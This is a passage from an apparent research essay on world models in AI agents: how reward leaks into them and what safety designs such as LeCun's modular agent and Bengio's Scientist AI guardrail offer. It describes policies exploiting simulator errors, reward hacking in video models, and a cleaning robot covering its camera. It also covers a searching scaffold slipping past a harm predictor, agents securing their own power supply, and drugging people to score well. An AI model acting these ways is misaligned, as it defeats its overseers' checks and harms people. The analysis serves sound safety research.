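| Oasis, large version | 5 of 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| Oasis, small version | 0 of 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| Lucid-v1 | 0 of 16 | 1.0 second |

In Lucid-v1, the video broke down or the player's actions had no effect. The large Oasis model let the player place torches, fill a window with glass and open a door, but it failed at building. In one task, the player tried to make a wall three blocks wide and three high from wooden planks. After a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill the scene with large structures that the player had not built, which Hafner and colleagues call "autocompletion". Dreamer 4 showed the wall in the right shape, though the items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

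Hafner and colleagues attribute autocompletion to a poor understanding of the game's mechanics. In Minecraft a block appears only when someone places it, and a model that had learned this rule would not add blocks by itself.

Another reading is that Oasis predicts what builders usually intend. People who place several planks in a row are often starting a house, so a model that has learned from them may fill in the rest. A goal would then have entered the predictions through the data, though it would still be the builders' goal. Hafner and colleagues don't propose this, but the two readings are compatible, because a model that is unsure how actions change the world has to rely more on what usually follows.

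Oasis's short memory would strengthen this tendency. The memory holds 32 frames, or 1.6 seconds at 20 frames per second. After that, it no longer includes the player placing the first blocks. It includes part of a wall, which in recordings of Minecraft often belongs to a building. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent anybody's intention, only to have learned which images go together.

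Popular AI reports that viewers noticed similar errors in Google's demonstrations of Genie 4. In a scene with a dragon, a second castle appeared as the camera moved. In another clip, a motorcyclist gained a helmet mid-ride, although Google's prompt had asked for a rider without one. These were casual observations of a few clips, but no character was building the second castle, and most pictures of motorcyclists include a helmet. So a model can add typical objects without predicting anyone's plans, which makes the intention reading of Oasis less compelling.

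An experiment could separate the explanations better. A player would place the same few blocks in two scenes, arranged like the corner of a house in one and scattered at random in the other, and then stand still. If the model generated houses only from the corner, it would at least be responding to the pattern. To test whether it represents the builder, researchers could show it a longer history in which the player keeps building small walls and leaving them unfinished. A model that tracked this player's intentions should then stop completing the walls, while one that had only learned what Minecraft buildings look like would probably keep completing them.

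### World action models

Dreamer 4 keeps its predictions independent of the task by restricting what its transformer can attend to. Robotics developers, by contrast, are increasingly building networks that learn to predict video and choose actions together. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classes these world action models as planners because they output actions. It argues that rendering a cup, predicting what happens when someone pushes it and planning how to pick it up draw on much the same knowledge.

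In the simplest version, a network with weights θ has the loss

L(θ) = L_video(θ) + λ L_action(θ)

where λ sets the weight of the action loss. The video loss compares predicted frames with recorded ones, and the action loss compares predicted actions with those of a demonstrator. The gradients of both change the shared weights, much as in Dreamer 4's second phase.

The difference lies in what the prediction depends on. A network that produces video and actions from an image and an instruction has to learn

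p(video, actions | image, instruction) = p(actions | image, instruction) × p(video | image, instruction, actions)

The first factor is a policy. In the second, the instruction should not affect an accurate physical forecast once the actions are known. But if every demonstration succeeds, the network can rely on the instruction instead of the actions, and the predicted video will tend to show success. An operator therefore learns little from the video about whether the robot's plan will work.

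NVIDIA describes adapting the backbone of Cosmos 3, the large shared part of the network, to follow instructions and control a robot. Unless the backbone stays frozen during this adaptation, training on the action loss changes weights that are also used to predict video.

A developer can build an agent from Cosmos's prediction modes alone. The video mode generates a video of a robot carrying out an instruction, the inverse dynamics mode infers the actions that would produce it, and the robot performs them. This doesn't require a training loss that rewarded the video model for success, but the model's prediction now serves as the robot's plan. The predictor's lack of its own goal helps less in such a system, because the operator's instruction supplies one and the model's errors carry over directly into the robot's behaviour.

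The performance gains are real but hard to attribute to joint training. When NVIDIA wrote up Cosmos 3, a version it had trained further as a robot policy ranked first on RoboArena, which compares robot policies. *What Should a Robot Dream About?* mentions a video model with 14 billion parameters that also controls robots on tasks it has not practised, and world action models that adapted to a new robot after half an hour of play data. But according to the essay, comparisons between planners and policies almost always change the network, the data and the perception system at the same time. World Labs is cautious about robot planners in general, noting that almost all the impressive demonstrations took place in heavily constrained laboratories. Companies are still going ahead, and Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, lists world action models among the open technologies that NVIDIA introduced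 at a robotics conference in November.

Some researchers now ask whether a world action model needs to generate video of the future when it runs, once its policy is good enough. Leaving the video out would save a lot of computation. But the world model would then only help train the policy, and an overseer would no longer have a prediction to inspect.

### Rewarding a world model for its predictions

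Reinforcement learning can also train the world model itself. RLVR-World, a method from 2025, takes its name from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to improve language models on problems with checkable answers. The world model receives a situation x and an action a, generates several predictions ŷ, and gets a reward R for how well each matches the recorded outcome y. The update follows the gradient

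E[ R(ŷ, y) × ∇ log q(ŷ | x, a) ]

where q is the probability that the model gives its own prediction. Predictions that score well become more likely. The reward changes the weights that generate the prediction, so reinforcement learning acts directly on the world model. The method improved predictions of text games, web pages and robot video compared with ordinary training, which optimises the probability of each small piece of the output and not the accuracy of the finished result.

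The reward here measures accuracy against a recording, not an agent's success. Using it therefore doesn't end the separation, and Byrnes's argument mostly survives. He did ask for backpropagation instead of trial and error, but a model trained by trial and error has little to exploit when the scoring formula is fixed and the data is stored. It would have more to exploit if a learned judge scored video quality, since it could find images that the judge overrates.

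Rewarding accuracy can still damage the forecast. Suppose a cup stays upright 70% of the time after a certain push and falls 30% of the time. Under ordinary training with a log loss, the best model generates a fall in 30% of its predictions. If the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, this honest model earns

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

on average, while a model that always shows the cup upright earns 0.7. Reinforcement learning pushes the probability of a fall towards zero, unless the developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The result looks like optimism, but if falling were the likelier outcome, the same training would make the model too pessimistic. Either way, an overseer loses the less likely outcome, which may be the one worth knowing about.

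Chu and colleagues define the value of world models by the quality of the decisions they enable for agents. This is a sensible way to compare finished models, but using it as a training reward would bring back the incentive that the gradient argument excludes. Suppose a robot often knocks the cup over when it reaches from the left. If the model falsely predicts that this always happens, the robot will avoid that side and succeed more often. An accuracy reward would correct the exaggeration as long as the recordings include some successful reaches from the left, but rewarding the model for the robot's success would reinforce the false prediction because it helped the robot.

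This resembles the objective of Eysenbach and colleagues, which trains a model towards high return, but theirs also penalises unrealistic transitions. A developer could combine the two rewards in the same way, and the weight on accuracy would then determine how much reward the model could gain by distorting its predictions. How developers score a world model's predictions therefore matters more than whether they train it with reinforcement learning. They can score the predictions against a recording or by what an agent achieves with them.

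## What separation offers to safe design, and where it fails

Reward can influence a world model through its training loss, its data, or a team's choice of which model to keep. Developers can restrict all three, often with a modest loss in performance. But these restrictions do little about some dangers that can arise even when the world model has no goals.

### Six measures and what they cost

| Measure | What it keeps out | What can still get in |
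|---|---|---|
| Train on observations before anyone defines a reward | Losses on reward, value and the agent's policy | The goals of whoever acted in the recordings |
| Collect data without regard to reward | The uneven coverage that a reward-seeking policy leaves | The goals of other people in the scene, and any reward losses |
| Stop reward and value gradients | Direct training on reward and value | Reward-seeking data, and losses on episode endings |
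| Freeze the model before policy training | Changes that serve the policy | Whatever the model learned earlier |
| Hide the task from the predictor | Predictions that depend on the assigned task | Gradients from the agent's losses, if the weights are shared |
| Choose models by accuracy on fixed recordings | Selection for the agent's success | Biases in the recordings |

Training first on observations works well when someone can collect good data in advance. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, describes a planner whose world model learns from recorded images and actions without reward labels. The planner receives its goal only at test time, as a picture. The network encodes the picture as a latent state, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that state.

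Harder tasks make this order difficult to keep. Ha and Schmidhuber could rely on random driving because their track was simple. For worlds that an agent needs some skill to explore, they proposed repeatedly gathering new data with the agent and training the model to predict the agent's next action and reward as well as the next image. This would deliberately train the policy into the world model, which they expected to absorb skills such as walking so that the small controller could concentrate on higher-level ones.

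Collecting data without regard to reward can improve the model. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, following varied instructions from a vision-language model. They compared a world model trained on six hours of this play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Both predicted successful actions about equally well, but the play-trained model had a lower visual error on missed grasps (0.066 versus 0.080). Models trained on human demonstrations most often went wrong by showing a success where the real robot had failed. A policy that practised inside the demonstration-trained model exploited such mistakes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Practice inside the play-trained model raised real success rates by up to 65%.

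The world model trained only on recordings of people playing freely with the objects gave the worst estimates of how well policies would do, despite the variety in that data, perhaps because the policies behaved so differently from the people. The full method also reintroduces a little information about the task, since Yin and colleagues order the play data by its similarity to successful demonstrations.

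A model built for no particular task gives up some performance. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained robot policies inside a world model that had seen no data from the test tasks, and the policies succeeded 52.3% of the time. Fine-tuning the world model on 500 recordings from those tasks raised this to 66.0%. Reinforcement learning with about 500 attempts in the simulator that served as the real environment reached only 47.9%.

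The effect of stopping gradients on performance depends on what else trains the model. DreamerV2 lost little without reward gradients because it had images to learn from, while MuDreamer, which doesn't learn by reconstructing images, depended heavily on value. However, image reconstruction can also hurt performance on some tasks. *Simulation Distillation* (2026), which pretrains robot world models in a simulator, reports that adding reconstruction slightly helped a four-legged robot but made performance at handling objects much worse.

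Dreamer 4 lost only a small improvement by freezing its world model. Hiding the task from the model should also do little harm, because a predictor that already receives the actions seldom needs information about their purpose.

Choosing models by accuracy is probably the hardest measure for a competitive team to accept. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), agents earned a reward for correctly predicting the next state. As a control, some agents had to match the wrong next state instead. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, these agents predicted less accurately but kept much of the improvement in task scores. A team that selects for accuracy may therefore reject the agent that performs tasks best. Some developers are instead training video world models directly on task rewards. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) documents that this training led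 to videos that got high scores without showing the task done properly.

### LeCun's separate modules

Yann LeCun proposed an agent built from separate modules when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six of them. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. The actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and the cost module scores the results. The actor then outputs the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

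The world model would learn mostly from observation. It predicts an abstract representation of the next stretch of video, and its encoder may drop details that are hard to predict, such as the positions of individual leaves beside a road. The cost module has a fixed intrinsic cost, which measures immediate "discomfort", and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost.

LeCun's design leaves two ways for the task to influence the world model, despite their apparent separation. First, the configurator may adjust the world model's parameters to suit the task, so the task isn't hidden from the model. Second, LeCun wants gradients of the cost to flow back through the other modules "for planning, reasoning, or learning". Planning needs these gradients only to improve the actions, as in DreamerV1. If they also update the world model's weights, the cost becomes one of the model's training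 signals.

Even with both openings closed, the agent is only as safe as its intrinsic cost. The proposal assumes that engineers can write one that leads to good behaviour in situations they haven't foreseen.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI relies on a predictor without goals and supplies any agency separately. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that training AI to maximise reward can produce harmful goals even when the reward is correct. Its example is a game agent that learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin usually lay, instead of learning to collect the coin.

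In the 2026 version, ordinary code called a scaffold proposes actions and asks the Predictor how likely each is to cause harm. A guardrail then blocks an action if

log[ p / (1 − p) ] − log[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ] > α

Here p is the predicted probability of harm if the system acts, p₀ is the probability if it does nothing, and α is a threshold that people set. *AI Safety* gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. If the patch would raise the predicted risk of a serious failure from 1% to 2%, the left-hand side would be about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. If the Predictor wrongly estimated the new risk at 1.2%, the left-hand side would be about 0.18 and the threshold would allow the patch.

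The design needs both consequence-invariant training and data with enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. Bengio and colleagues leave out harm caused by honest mistakes, and they don't try to prove that an agentic scaffold built on the Predictor is safe.

They expect serious harm to need many coordinated false reassurances, but a scaffold that searches may need only one. Suppose the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A single harmful proposal gets through 0.1% of the time, but if the scaffold keeps trying different harmful plans, the chance that at least one of 1,000 gets through is

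1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This can happen even if the Predictor has no goal. Adding a second check with the same error rate, but with errors independent of the first, would bring the figure back to about 0.1%. A second predictor trained on the same data would probably share many of the first one's errors, so it would help much less.

### Pointing a planner at a concept

*Fast LeWorldModel* uses a picture to set the goal for a planner that works inside a world model. This method is simple and suits a task like pushing a block to a marked spot, but no picture expresses a goal like respecting someone's wishes. The planner also can't account for any difference the encoder drops. If the latent state doesn't record whether a vase behind the block is intact, a plan that breaks the vase scores as well as one that doesn't.

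*Finding Goals in the World Model* aims at a person's values instead. Once its procedure has located the person in the model, it looks for goals that would explain what the person does. For each candidate goal U, it measures how good the person's policy π is at achieving it:

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does better than π at U)

It then combines this score with a preference for simple goals. In one version, the probability of a goal is

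P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) × 2^g

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program that specifies U.

Suppose only one random policy in 1,024 gets through a maze faster than a certain player. The player then scores 10 bits for the goal of reaching the exit. Half of all random policies touch more walls than the player does, so the player scores 1 bit for the goal of touching as many walls as possible. If the two goals are equally simple, the exit goal is 2⁹, or 512, times as likely under this procedure. An occasional wrong turn lowers the score a little, but explaining it doesn't require a strange goal.

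For this plan to work, researchers must be able to find the computation in the model that represents the person and replace it with other policies. According to the proposal itself, it is unclear even in principle how to do this in a neural network. The search could also settle on chess programs or evolution, which may score higher than people and have simpler goals. And people may not behave enough like goal-seekers for them to endorse the result.

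The choice of architecture is also a problem, because the proposal needs a pure predictor but takes EfficientZero as its template. Developers would have to remove that agent's losses on reward, value and search results. The proposal acknowledges that systems trained as a whole may well reach advanced capabilities first, but argues that training the parts separately should take less data. One contributor later concluded that agents like EfficientZero were unlikely to reach those capabilities at all, and expected networks to learn the important search internally.

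### Policies that cheat inside the model

A policy that trains inside a world model benefits from any error that makes its actions look better than they are. In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments with Doom, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some runs. It could also sometimes make a forming fireball disappear by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent also had access to the simulator's internal state, which made such weaknesses easier to find.

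Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulation less predictable. A temperature setting controls how randomly the simulator samples from the world model's predictions. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The table shows the average number of time steps each agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | In the simulation | In the real game |
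|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent scored nearly perfectly in the simulation but did slightly worse than random play in the real game, where random play survives for 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent could no longer reliably exploit the simulation, and it comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task. Higher temperatures made the simulation too noisy to learn in.

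Scores in the simulation fall as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to choose the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it by testing their agents in Doom itself, but a developer whose robot will work in a hospital can't test bad policies so freely.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model can almost always be exploited. If the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, any model that neither ranks all policies correctly nor treats them all as equal must rank some worse policy above a better one. Its errors cannot be limited to treating some policies as equally good when one is better. This is true even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

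A reversal may be too small to matter, and training may never find it. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large one. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the limit is

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

where δ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the difference between probability distributions, and ε is the largest reversal the designer will accept. The agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must not exceed H. With ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. So a model has to become a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about nine times further ahead.

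Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If the theorem applied to Minecraft, the same guarantee would require its world model's worst error to be below about 0.00001. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. A policy won't necessarily exploit a model that misses the bound, but a low average prediction error isn't enough to rule that out.

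Robotics researchers have found other remedies. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises stretches of imagined experience where the world model's predictions look badly wrong. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, at which point the simulated box jumped into its grasp. The researchers recorded this policy running on the real robot and retrained the model on the new recordings together with 16.5 hours of earlier play. The updated model no longer made the mistake.

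This kind of repair conflicts with two of the isolation measures, because the researchers had to unfreeze the model and used a reward-seeking policy to decide which data it needed. A developer would probably still be right to make the repair, since a model that a policy has already learned to exploit seems a more pressing risk than weaker isolation. Training the repaired model only on observations and actions would at least keep reward out of its loss.

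### A good model with a badly aimed planner

Correcting errors in a goal-free world model doesn't correct the planner's goal, but it does make the planner better at achieving that goal. Suppose a cleaning robot loses points for any mess its camera detects. With a crude world model, the robot can work out only that sweeping removes mess. A better model also correctly predicts that a cloth over the lens would hide all the mess, so the robot covers its camera.

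In what Byrnes regards as the central failure of model-based reinforcement learning, every part works as intended, but together the parts produce and carry out a harmful plan.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes examines the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design, which LeCun suggests could include something like hunger, pain and curiosity. If hunger makes a capable agent avoid running out of power, the agent has a reason to secure its own supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Dropping hunger wouldn't help much, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running and gain control over its situation.

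LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a cost that falls when nearby people are happy. Byrnes describes how engineers might build such a drive. People would rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, and the engineers would train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze that network inside the cost module. An agent could then get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and putting them on morphine and heroin drips so that they kept thanking it.

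Freezing the network stops the agent from changing how situations are scored, but the agent can still search for situations that the network scores wrongly. It can similarly exploit the critic's errors on plans unlike those the critic learned from. The Doom agent exploited errors in the dynamics in the same way, whereas here the errors are in the cost, and a more accurate world model makes the search more effective. Byrnes thinks that a safe intrinsic cost probably exists, since people can be kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

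### Who adds the policy, and what separate parts make possible

Turning a predictor into an agent can take very little. The Doom agent's controller had 1,088 parameters, while its world model had about 6.1 million. The planner in *Fast LeWorldModel* needs only a picture of the goal.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents Bengio's design as one that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own, but people can still use those predictions to pursue their own goals. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from building the Predictor into an agent, and they leave deliberate misuse out of scope. Their guardrail is code around the Predictor, so anyone with the weights can run it without the guardrail. Developers can keep the weights private and monitor how people use the system, but they can't do either through training.

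Byrnes argues that separation gives engineers places to intervene. If they know which part stores predictions and which stores values, they can check the predictions against recordings, replace the reward function without retraining the dynamics, or inspect an imagined future before the agent acts. MuZero, with its single loss, gives them much less opportunity to do this. The commenter who doubted such labels replied that the critic may estimate value poorly and the actor may fail to follow it, so knowing what a part is for doesn't establish what it does. That is a good reason to test the parts separately, which is easier when engineers can tell them apart.

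*Simulation Distillation* shows the benefit of separation and its limit. The researchers first trained the world model and the reward and value heads in a simulator. On the real robot, they updated the dynamics but kept the two heads frozen, since accurate reward labels are rarely available there. The updated model predicted when the robot's feet would slip, which the original had failed to do. When the researchers let the encoder change as well, performance collapsed because the frozen heads received latent states unlike those they were trained on.

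The same could happen to a goal defined by a concept in the model. An update to the encoder might move the concept within the latent space, and the planner would then pursue something else. The problem is obvious when a robot falls over, but a planner with a slightly wrong goal might still appear to work. Engineers would therefore have to check what the goal refers to after every such update.
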